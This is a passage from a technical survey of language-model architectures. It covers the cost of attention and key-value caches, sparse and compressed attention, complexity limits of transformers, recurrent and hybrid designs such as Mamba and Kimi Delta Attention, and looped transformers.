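The difference also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. When given a list of at least 70 names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower losses than transformers of the same size, so a model can predict text better on average and still be worse at finding a particular detail in it.

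Some of the Mamba models' summaries were large enough to hold the text, so the models failed partly because of what they had learned to store. In a different test, the recurrent models did perfectly on long inputs when they received the search term before the text, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. A person listening for one name in a long list has the same advantage over someone who is told the name after hearing the list.

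### Attention and memory in the brain

Finding a value by matching a key resembles recalling a memory from a cue. In 2022, James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens showed that a transformer with a different way of encoding position is closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus. Their transformer developed units that behaved like place cells and like grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations.

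Samuel Gershman, Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie argue in *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) that the hippocampus and the neocortex may divide the work of a key-value memory. This could explain why people sometimes recognise something as familiar but can't recall anything about it, as if the key had matched but the value had not been retrieved. The researchers call these connections speculative. Their theory predicts that when similar memories become more distinct over time, the change is reversible, but at the time of writing nobody had tested this.

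Attention is probably a poor model of how people follow a sentence. Jelassi and colleagues point out that people can memorise only very short sequences but can translate a whole novel if they can look back at the text. They also cite evidence that the brain processes language more like a recurrent model.

### The cost of long inputs

If each token attends to itself and every earlier token, a text of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in each head. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 2 million for 2,000, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

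Many heads and layers repeat these comparisons, but the rest of the network also takes a lot of computation. For each new token, a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and 64 heads of size 128 in each layer uses about 140 billion operations to apply its weights, plus about 2.6 million operations of attention for each earlier token. Attention therefore takes more computation than applying the weights only after about 53,000 tokens.

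Memory is often a problem sooner. To avoid recalculating the keys and values of earlier tokens every time it writes a new one, a transformer keeps them in a key-value cache. Suppose the 64 heads share eight sets of keys and values, and each number takes two bytes. The cache for one token then takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. At 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 40 GiB. At a million tokens it takes about 328 GB, close to the rough figure of 320 GB that Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, gives for a model of this size. The weights themselves take only 140 GB at two bytes each.

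All users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation normally needs its own cache. The chip also has to read that cache again for every new token, so a long conversation takes up both memory and memory bandwidth.

### Ways to make attention cheaper

The model in this example already saves memory by sharing eight sets of keys and values among its 64 heads. In the original transformer, every head had its own set, which here would increase the cache to 320 GiB at 131,072 tokens. Raschka describes sharing as the new standard and says that it barely affects quality in most tests, though the DeepSeek-V2 paper found that it did somewhat worse than separate sets.

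DeepSeek-V2 stores each token's keys and values as a shorter list of numbers, which it expands to compute attention. This requires an extra multiplication but uses less memory, and in the developers' tests it worked slightly better than ordinary attention.

Another option is to restrict some layers to recent tokens, as Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six layers use only the most recent 1,024 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the cache is about 17 percent of the size it would be if every layer kept the full text. Distant information can still reach a token through the remaining layers.

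Sparse attention keeps the whole text available but uses only a small part of it for each token. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small additional network called an indexer gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ w(t, j) · max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

The sum is over the indexer's heads, q and k are its own queries and keys, and w is the weight for each head. The main attention then uses only the highest-scoring tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) reports that there are 2,048 of these, so at 131,072 tokens the main attention uses one in every 64 earlier tokens.

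The indexer itself still compares every pair of tokens. Each of its operations takes about a tenth of the compute of one in the main attention, but *IndexCache* notes that the total becomes significant for long texts and proposes sharing the selection between layers. *AttentionIndex* (2026) tries to speed up the selection, and evaluates faster methods by how many of the same top-scoring tokens they find.

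*DeepSeek-V4* combined selection with compression, which merges groups of neighbouring tokens into single cache entries. With a context of a million tokens, its larger model needs 27 percent as much computation for each new token as DeepSeek-V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model released in September that also shares cache entries between layers and stores each number in four bits. According to DeepSeek-AI, lengthening the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million increases this model's computation for each new token by only a quarter.

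| Design | Cache per token (bytes) | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Example with 64 separate sets of keys and values | 2,621,440 | 320 GiB |
| Example with eight shared sets | 327,680 | 40 GiB |
| DeepSeek's first model | about 389,000 | 47 GiB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 0.4 GiB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.1 GiB |

The figures for the last two models leave out a small additional cache for recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the length of the text.

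The argument for a limit on copying in recurrent models doesn't rule out exact recall from a cache this small. A random token from a vocabulary the size of Instella-MoE's contains about 17 bits, or just over two bytes, and even 890 bytes is about 400 times that. Compression could still lose details in practice if training doesn't teach the model to keep them.

### What the lower bounds assume

Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that no algorithm can compute standard attention much faster than in quadratic time if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. According to this conjecture, when a logical formula with n true-or-false variables is sufficiently complicated, no method of finding values that satisfy it is substantially faster than trying all 2^n combinations.

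Their result left open whether a fast algorithm could give a rough answer in every case. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) answered most of this question. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm can always answer 0.5 and be wrong by at most 0.5. The paper proved that, under the same conjecture, no algorithm substantially faster than quadratic can guarantee a smaller error on every input.

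The proof uses attention to find the closest pair of binary lists across two collections. One collection supplies the queries and the other the keys, and similar lists get high scores. Haverbeck and colleagues add dummy keys whose score acts as a threshold. If a real key is close enough to a query, it takes nearly all the attention away from the dummies, and this is detectable even from a rough estimate of the output. Repeating the test with different thresholds finds a pair that is at least nearly the closest. A fast approximation of attention would therefore solve the closest-pair problem faster than the conjecture allows.

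The same difficulty remains if an algorithm can spend a long time organising the cache before the query arrives, and even if one key receives most of the attention and the algorithm only has to return a small set containing it. So no fast indexer can guarantee that it will always select the right tokens.

These are worst-case results, and real text may be much easier than the inputs in the proof. They also apply only when the keys are long enough and their entries large enough, and both thresholds rise slowly as the text grows. Below those thresholds, fast and very accurate algorithms exist. The theorems don't show that predicting text requires quadratic time, although Dubach treats the quadratic bound as a proven ceiling on the transformer. A model could predict text well with a faster operation that doesn't approximate attention closely.

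### What one pass can compute

Instella-MoE repeats its pair of layers 27 times whether the input has ten tokens or 10,000. A longer input adds calculations that the network does in parallel, but no more steps in which one calculation can use the result of an earlier one.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this limit precise using circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that in one pass a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, if the precision of its internal numbers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to identify any position in the input. *Transformers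 in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the result to much higher precision than real models use.

Tracking a ball under shuffled cups is a simple example of a problem that may lie outside this class. Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the one in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 1, then 3 and 4. The first swap moves the ball to position 5, the third moves it to position 1, and the other two don't move it.

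In 1989, David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 doesn't include all of NC1, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find the ball among five cups in one pass for every number of swaps. This limit doesn't apply to three or four cups, which circuits of fixed depth can track.

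The limit may not matter for lists of realistic length. A network could combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,000 swaps, and 27 would cover over 100 million. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result doesn't rule out solving hard problems when the input is short enough.

A transformer can have enough layers to carry out a procedure and still struggle to learn it. Jelassi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bingbin Liu and colleagues in which models had to remember the latest value of a single bit while ignoring distractions. A fixed-depth circuit can do this easily, but transformers made mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of sequences. LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, generalised easily.

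Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, replacing attention wouldn't remove those limits unless the new design also gave up some parallelism, for example by repeating layers more often on longer inputs.

### Writing the steps down

A model can get around the limit by writing intermediate results. For the five cups, it could write "5, 5, 1, 1", giving the ball's position after each swap. Each number depends only on the previous position and the next swap, so the model can easily compute it in one pass. The number of successive steps then grows with the amount of text the model writes.

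Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. In a later paper, they proved that a transformer allowed to write enough intermediate steps can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the computer's running time grows no faster than some power of the input length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

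The written steps also have to be correct. If a model has a 99.9 percent chance of getting each of 1,000 steps right and never corrects a mistake, it reaches the right final position only about 37 percent of the time. Writing the steps takes at least 1,000 additional tokens, each requiring another pass through the network and another entry in the cache. A model with access to a programming tool can avoid most of these errors and extra tokens by writing a short program that does the swaps.

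### Which limits matter in 2026

Writing the steps down lets a model overcome a limit on its reasoning but takes more computation and memory, and these demands have clearly held back recent systems. *DeepSeek-V4* identifies quadratic attention as an obstacle to long reasoning and to tasks involving many documents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that storing and moving the caches are becoming larger problems now that sparse attention has reduced the computation. Programs that work on a task for hours often return to the same long history, so their operators must either store its cache or recalculate it.

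The worst-case bounds on approximating attention have had less visible effect. DeepSeek-AI reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash with about a quarter of the cache, which shows that a model can improve considerably while using attention that no theorem guarantees to be accurate. The compression may still have hurt performance, because the newer model is also nearly twice as large and had more training data, which could have made up for any loss.

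There is also little sign that the TC0 limit has stopped models from solving hard problems when they can write at length. In DeepSeek-AI's own tests, V4.1-Flash did about as well as the best open models in mathematics and competitive programming, where solutions often take many dependent steps. The limit matters more when a model has to answer immediately. DeepSeek-AI says V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, a weakness with no obvious connection to attention.

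## Recurrent and hybrid models

The key-value cache grows because attention stores every token's key and value separately. A recurrent model combines them in a state, a block of numbers whose size never changes, so the millionth token takes no more memory or work than the thousandth. But new information has to share that fixed space with what is already there.

### From attention to a fixed state

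Softmax attention raises e to the power of each score, so it has to compare the query with every key one at a time. Without that step and the division by the total, the output for a query q is the sum of (q · k)v over the earlier tokens. A model can then combine the keys and values first and apply the query afterwards:

Σ (q · k)v = (Σ vkᵀ)q = Sq

Here vkᵀ is a table that contains each entry of the value multiplied by each entry of the key. For every new token, the model only has to update the state:

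S ← S + vkᵀ

This is linear attention, which Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues presented in a slightly more elaborate form in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020). If keys and values have 128 entries each, the state of one head holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. An ordinary cache stores 256 numbers per token, so it reaches that size after 64 tokens.

### Replacing a stored value

Suppose a story puts Anna in the kitchen and Ben in the garden. The key for Anna's location is (1, 0) and the key for Ben's is (0, 1). The value for the kitchen is (4, 0) and the value for the garden is (1, 3). The state is a two-by-two table with (4, 0) as its first column and (1, 3) as its second, and the query (1, 0) returns the first column.

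Now Anna moves to the office, which has the value (0, 4). Linear attention adds this to the value already stored for Anna, so looking her up returns (4, 4), a mixture of the kitchen and the office.

A forgetting gate multiplies the whole state by a number α between 0 and 1 before each write. With α = 0.5, Anna's entry becomes (2, 4), which is closer to the office. But Ben's entry shrinks to (0.5, 1.5), although he hasn't moved.

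The delta rule removes only what the state holds under the current key:

S ← S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged when the two are multiplied, and k has length 1. β sets how much of the old value to replace. With β = 1, Anna's entry becomes (0, 4) and Ben's stays the same. With β = 0.5, Anna's becomes (2, 2), halfway between the two places. The rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between what the state returns for k and what it should return. Some experimental models take this idea much further.

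The table shows the result of Anna's move under five designs, with β = 1 and a gate of 0.5. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate gate for each column, here set to 0.5 and 1.

| Design | New state | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + vkᵀ | (4, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Mamba-2 | αS + γvkᵀ, with γ = 1 | (2, 4) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| DeltaNet | S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | (0, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Gated DeltaNet | αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | (0, 4) | (0.5, 1.5) |
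| Kimi Delta Attention | S Diag(α)(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | (0, 4) | (1, 3) |

A model that never forgets eventually fills its state with information that is no longer useful, so Gated DeltaNet has an advantage over DeltaNet even though it may seem worse here. Its gate can clear many old entries at once when the subject changes. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can clear entries more selectively.

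Mamba is a state-space model, a type of model from control engineering that describes how an incoming signal changes a hidden state over time. Early versions treated every token alike, whereas Mamba uses the current token to calculate how much to forget and how much to write. Mamba-2 simplified the forgetting to a single α per head, which made training faster but lost some flexibility.

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) made three further changes. Each update can also include the previous token's key and value, the state can rotate as well as fade, and an optional version writes several key-value pairs per token. The extra pairs add little time because the chip is mostly waiting for data. When generating text, a Mamba layer does about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves, while an Nvidia H100 chip could do about 295 per byte.

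RWKV and xLSTM also fit this scheme. Early versions of RWKV used fading, and the seventh added a more general delta rule that can erase each column at a different strength. xLSTM is a modern revision of the LSTM, and its main variant updates its state much as Mamba-2 does, with one gate for forgetting and another for writing.

Older recurrent networks passed their state through a nonlinear function at every step, which forced them to train one token at a time. The newer designs leave out that function, so a training program can divide a text into chunks, process each chunk much as attention would, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next.

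### Recall of many items

A state with two columns has room for only two perpendicular keys. Suppose the story adds Cara, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (3, 0). Starting from DeltaNet's row in the table, the delta rule stores Cara's location exactly but changes Anna's entry from (0, 4) to (1.3, 1.1) and Ben's from (1, 3) to (2.8, −0.8). With 128 entries per key, a head can hold up to 128 items without such interference. Larger states hold more, but the chip has to read and rewrite them for every token.

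The update rule affects how well a model uses this space. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained tiny two-layer models to reverse random strings, look up several values by their keys, and track the contents of 64 stacks. Kimi Delta Attention did best on all three tasks as the texts grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2, which has a gate but no delta rule, failed at all three.

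Better update rules have not closed the gap between recurrent models and transformers. Lahoti and colleagues trained a transformer and several recurrent models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on the same 100 billion tokens. On a test of retrieving specific details from US Food and Drug Administration documents, the transformer scored 58.4 percent and the recurrent models scored between 23 and 30 percent. The gap was much smaller on ordinary question answering, where a model can often rely on what it learned in training.

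Part of the gap comes from training. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) measured loss on tokens that a model could predict by recalling earlier text. When that text was at least 512 tokens back, four linear-attention designs trained with two changes combined had a loss 0.03 to 0.15 lower than a normally trained softmax model. At shorter distances, their loss was still 0.06 to 0.15 higher.

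But the same changes lowered the softmax model's long-distance loss by 0.37, so it still led the linear designs by 0.22 to 0.34 when both had the improved training. Standard training evidently leaves some of the ability of both recurrent states and attention unused.

### Tracking a changing state

In 2024, William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal proved that early state-space models, including Mamba, have the same limit as transformers. With numbers of realistic precision, both kinds of model can in one pass solve only problems in TC0. This holds even though state-space models update a state after every token, which might seem to suit them to following a ball under shuffled cups.

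This is because each entry of such a state only fades. A circuit of fixed depth can compute how much of an old entry remains by multiplying all the gates applied since then, in any order. The final position of a ball, however, depends on the order of the swaps.

Fading even makes some easy problems awkward, such as keeping track of a light that is initially off and changes with every press of a switch. A gate of −1 could represent the repeated flipping by changing a number's sign at each press, but a gate between 0 and 1 can't because it can shrink a number but never change its sign.

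The delta rule can provide this if β is allowed to go up to 2. It multiplies whatever the state holds under the current key by 1 − β, which is −1 when β = 2. With the right key, the same operation can also swap two cups. Let a row of the state be (1, 0), with the 1 marking the ball, and let k = (1, −1)/√2. Then

I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

This matrix swaps the two entries, so the row becomes (0, 1). For five cups, k has 1/√2 and −1/√2 in the positions of the two cups being swapped and zeros elsewhere. One update per swap is enough for a list of any length. Training can still combine the updates in pairs, just as a network could combine neighbouring swaps, so most of the computation can still run in parallel.

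Mamba-3 uses rotations instead, and half a turn also flips a sign. Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. The tasks included parity, which is the light-switch problem, and arithmetic on a small set of numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Guessing would score about 0.

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
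|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 without rotations | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative values allowed | 100 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

Parity is within TC0, so solving it doesn't show that Mamba-3 exceeds the transformer's limit. Lahoti and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with such easier problems. Rotations in the same plane give the same result in any order, so they can't by themselves represent the cup swaps.

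It is uncertain how much this helps with ordinary text. A transformer can already get around the limit by writing its steps down, so the advantage would matter most when a model has to follow many small changes without writing anything, such as changes to a variable's value in a long piece of code.

### Comparisons on equal terms

In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared Mamba, transformer and hybrid models fairly by giving each 8 billion weights and training them on the same text, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models did well on many tests but fell behind the transformer when they had to copy from the input or learn from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

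Zhang and colleagues tested a larger hybrid with a newer rule. It has 48 billion weights, uses 3 billion of them per token, and has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each full-attention layer. For comparison, they also trained a full-attention model and a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, using the same recipe and 1.4 trillion tokens for each of the three models.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
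|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| EvalPlus (coding), after fine-tuning | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| Average on long inputs | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

*Kimi Linear* reports that its hybrid outperformed full attention overall, but it tied on MATH and did worse on a few other tasks, contrary to the abstract's claim of a sizeable lead on every task. At a million tokens, the hybrid generated text up to six times as fast as full attention and used up to 75 percent less cache. The older Gated DeltaNet hybrid was slightly better than full attention on most short tests but worse on long inputs. The choice of recurrent layer can therefore determine whether a hybrid outperforms full attention.

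Zhang and colleagues also varied the ratio of layers in a smaller model and measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on held-out text.

| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The differences are small. The best ratio lowered the loss by about 0.02 compared with attention alone. The case for three to one is that it is at least as accurate as the alternatives with more attention and uses less memory.

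Mamba-3, which uses no attention, scored slightly higher than a transformer on short inputs. Lahoti and colleagues' transformer averaged 55.4 percent on seven standard tests, compared with 55.7 for Mamba-2, 55.8 for Gated DeltaNet, 56.4 for the basic Mamba-3, and 57.6 for the Mamba-3 version that writes several pairs per token. These tests rarely require a model to remember much, and the models were trained on stretches of only 2,048 tokens. In a separate speed test, a transformer of similar size took about as long as Mamba-3 to process and generate 512 tokens, but seven times as long for 16,384.

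Lahoti and colleagues largely solved the recall problem by adding one attention layer for every five recurrent ones. These hybrids scored between 52 and 71 percent on the FDA documents, compared with 58.4 percent for the transformer. But their behaviour was hard to predict. In an easy test of finding a hidden phrase in 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, a Mamba-3 hybrid scored 36 percent. Adding a single normalisation step to each Mamba-3 layer raised this to 100 percent but lowered the hybrid's score on the FDA documents.

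Olmo Hybrid needed less training data, which is further evidence for hybrids. Several groups using different recurrent layers have now found that hybrids have an advantage, though their estimates of its size differ. None of these studies is a controlled test at the scale of the strongest models.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models, the attention layers retrieve information from earlier in the text, and the recurrent layers help build the query that determines what to retrieve. The recurrent layers therefore do more than provide a less precise memory that takes less compute, and removing the attention layers would remove most of the exact lookup.

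### What open-weight models use in late 2026

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* records the layers of most prominent models with public weights. The table lists some of the largest recent hybrids. "Sparse" attention selects a limited number of earlier tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Model, release in 2026 | Weights | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July | 2.8 trillion | 69 Kimi Delta | 24 full | 2.9 to 1 |
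| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | 2.8 trillion | 69 Kimi Delta | 24 sparse | 2.9 to 1 |
| Enlarged Ling 3.0, October | 560 billion | 63 Kimi Delta | 9 full | 7 to 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June | 550 billion | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 full | 4 to 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, August | 320 billion | 34 Kimi Delta | 11 sparse | 3.1 to 1 |
| Solar Open 2, July | 250 billion | 36 Kimi Delta | 12 full | 3 to 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, August | 125 billion | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 sparse | 3 to 1 |

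Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3 is about 58 times as large, so the design works at that scale. Nobody has trained a matching 2.8-trillion-weight transformer, so we can't tell whether recurrence made K3 better.

The memory saving is easier to establish. The SGLang project, which develops software for running models, calculates that K3's cache grows by 27 KB per token, compared with 105 KB if all 93 layers used the same attention. At a million tokens, that is roughly 27 GB instead of 105 GB. The recurrent layers add a fixed state of about 54 MB on each chip.

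Hybrids are still a minority. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted 101 models up to late August, of which 22 had recurrent layers. That count includes some models as old as GPT-2 and several that reuse another entry's design. A more informative group is the gallery's 17 entries with at least 500 billion weights dated from July to November 2026. Four are recurrent hybrids, and three of those are K3 or models derived from it.

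None of the other 13 uses full attention in every layer either. Some restrict most of their layers to recent tokens, and others select or compress what each token can attend to. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which competes with K3 among the strongest open models, has 60 layers restricted to recent tokens and 10 that attend to the whole text. Developers of large open models have therefore largely abandoned the original transformer's use of full attention in every layer, but most have done so by limiting attention rather than adding recurrence. Developers of the strongest closed models don't publish their designs, so those models may use either approach.

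A company can also use different approaches at once. Z.ai put Kimi Delta Attention in GLM-5.3-Flash, but the much larger GLM-5.4, which the gallery added in November, uses sparse attention and runs its middle layers twice.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese company, adopted a hybrid early. Its MiniMax-01 model, released in January 2025, had seven layers of Lightning Attention, a fast form of linear attention, for each layer of softmax attention. But M2, released later that year, used full softmax attention in all 62 layers.

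According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, MiniMax tested models with Lightning Attention and models with sliding windows, which restrict a layer to recent tokens. At larger scales, these models were much worse at reasoning that had to connect clues from different parts of a long document.

The available scores cover only the sliding-window version. Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that this version and full attention both scored 99 on two retrieval tests with 32,000 tokens. On a test of finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens, the sliding-window version scored 72 and full attention scored 90. After fine-tuning, the sliding-window version did better than full attention on two agent tests but worse on several others, including a software-engineering one.

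MiniMax also had practical reasons. Recurrent states can be sensitive to rounding when a developer stores numbers in fewer bits. Some software also couldn't reuse a recurrent model's earlier calculations when many requests began with the same text. Coding agents often send such requests because they return to the same files. A key-value cache makes reuse easy because the entries for the shared beginning stay the same. A recurrent model can continue only from a point where the program saved its state. Raschka regards these as limits of current software that better tools could remove.

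MiniMax's M2.5 and M2.7 kept full attention, but M3, released in June 2026, uses it in only three layers and has a new sparse attention in the other 57. Its October successor uses sparse attention in all 60. The company now calls the quadratic growth of full attention an "inherent flaw". SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3* cites the company's claim that a 109-billion-weight test model with sparse attention performed about as well as one with ordinary attention, while using 28.4 times less attention computation per token at a million tokens of context.

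MiniMax's experience is a good reason to distrust hybrids that have passed only short tests. It is weaker evidence against current hybrids, because Lightning Attention lacks the delta rule that Kimi Linear relies on. InclusionAI also dropped Lightning Attention but kept recurrence. In April 2026, its Ling 2.6 model still had 70 layers of Lightning Attention and 10 of full attention, but Ling 3.0 replaced the Lightning Attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention.

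### Close relatives

Attention and the newer recurrent models are closer than their names suggest. In 2024, Tri Dao and Albert Gu showed that many state-space models, including Mamba-2, can be calculated in a form that looks like attention:

Y = (L ⊙ QKᵀ)V

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries of two tables. L contains zeros for later tokens and, for each earlier token, the product of all the gates since then. If every gate is 1, this is linear attention.

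The example with Anna gives the same answer both ways. After she moves to the office, the query (1, 0) has scores of 1, 0 and 1 with the three keys so far. With a gate of 0.5 at the last step, the weights are 0.5, 0 and 1. The output is 0.5 × (4, 0) + (0, 4) = (2, 4), which matches the output from Mamba-2's state.

Apart from the division by the total, softmax attention is linear attention with an infinitely large state. This is because e raised to the power of q · k equals the dot product of two infinitely long lists, one calculated from q and the other from k. No computer can store an infinitely large state, so the model keeps the individual keys and values instead.

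These results make it hard to say which models count as transformers. The mathematics allows Kimi K3, for example, to be described as either a transformer or a recurrent model. It can be seen as a transformer in which three quarters of the attention layers use a formula that takes less compute, because it still alternates layers that mix information between tokens with layers that process each token separately, and developers train it in much the same way as a standard transformer. But most of its mixing layers carry a fixed-size state, so it can also be seen as a recurrent model that uses some attention layers to look up earlier tokens.

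The difference in recall remains whatever the models are called. A finite state has to lose information as the text grows, and every large hybrid in Raschka's gallery keeps some attention layers to compensate. If such a hybrid replaced the transformer at the frontier, it would replace most of the transformer's attention but wouldn't show that a model can work with none. Of the 101 models in Raschka's August count, only xLSTM 7B has no self-attention.

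## Models that change depth, decoding order, memory or objective

Kimi K3 replaces most of its attention layers, but it still generates text from left to right, keeps its weights fixed while it processes text, and learns by predicting tokens. Some experimental models change these features, and others run the same layers more than once.

| Model | Input | What happens | Output | Attention | Backpropagation |
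|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | the text so far | the same layers run several times | probabilities for the next token | yes | yes |
| Masked diffusion model | a prompt followed by blanks | each pass fills in some of the blanks | a finished passage | yes | yes |
| Model with a learning memory | the text so far | part of the network changes its weights during reading | probabilities for the next token | in some versions | yes |
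| Joint-embedding predictive model | a video, image or text with a part missing | the network predicts a representation of the missing part | a list of numbers | usually | yes |

All four still rely on backpropagation, so none of them tests the learning rules that neuroscientists have proposed for the brain.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends a text through a block of layers, then sends the result through the same block again before converting it into probabilities. Each extra pass adds computation but no weights. The loop runs over layers, whereas a recurrent model's loop runs over tokens.

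In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained two looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller one has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers and can run all of them four times, for 96 layers of computation. After each pass, a small component called an exit gate gives a probability of stopping, so easy tokens can take less computation than hard ones. If these probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the first three passes, the total probability of having stopped is 0.1 after one pass, 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37 after two, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.75 after three. With a threshold of 0.7, the model stops after the third pass.

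The smaller Ouro matched Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer with 4 billion weights, on a set of varied reasoning tasks (71.0 against 70.95) and beat it on a mathematics test (82.4 against 59.6). It did worse on MMLU, which depends more on factual knowledge (67.4 against 73.2). But Ouro makes four passes through its 1.4 billion weights, which takes about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion, and the two models were trained on different text. The comparison therefore shows that looping can save memory for weights, but doesn't show that it makes better use of computation.

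Zhu and colleagues also ran controlled tests on small models. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per weight, but the looped ones were better at combining facts.

Looped models are harder to train because small effects build up over the passes. If each pass multiplies some part of a token's representation by 1.5, eight passes multiply it by about 26. Zhu and colleagues cut the number of passes from eight to four after the loss became unstable. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) linked such failures to this multiplication and introduced a model that keeps the factor below 1. The model trained successfully at all five step sizes tested, while an earlier design did so only at the smallest. With 1.3 billion weights, it scored about three points higher on a collection of language tests than a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, but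 it used more computation.

### Looping on an equal budget

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared looped models with an ordinary one. Every model ran 20 layers per token, so looping gave no advantage in computation. The ordinary model had 20 different layers. A model with four passes had only eight: two at the start, a block of four that ran four times, and two at the end. At equal training compute, the looped models had higher losses, and the gap grew with the number of passes.

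To measure the value of a repeat, Schwethelm and colleagues replaced the number of weights in the scaling law with

N(once) + r^φ · N(repeated)

where r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones, and if φ were 0, repeats would be useless. The fitted value was 0.46, so a block that runs four times is worth about 1.9 different blocks. A looped model with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but needed as much training computation as one with a billion. Improving how information passes between repeats raised φ to 0.65, so the figure partly reflects the design they used.

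A repeated layer is therefore worse than a new one, but it can still be useful if adding it doesn't reduce the model's total number of weights. In *SMELT* (2026), researchers from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other groups repeated layers this way in models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. One of their models ran the middle six of its 12 layers twice. To offset the extra computation, they shortened each token's list of numbers from 1,280 to 1,056, which removed weights. They restored the total by raising the number of sub-networks per layer from 192 to 288, and each token still used only some of the weights. They also kept the key-value cache about the same size.

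When all three budgets were closely matched, the looped models needed 6.8 to 18.0 percent less training computation to reach the same loss. The largest looped model had 54 billion weights. Two passes worked better than three or four.

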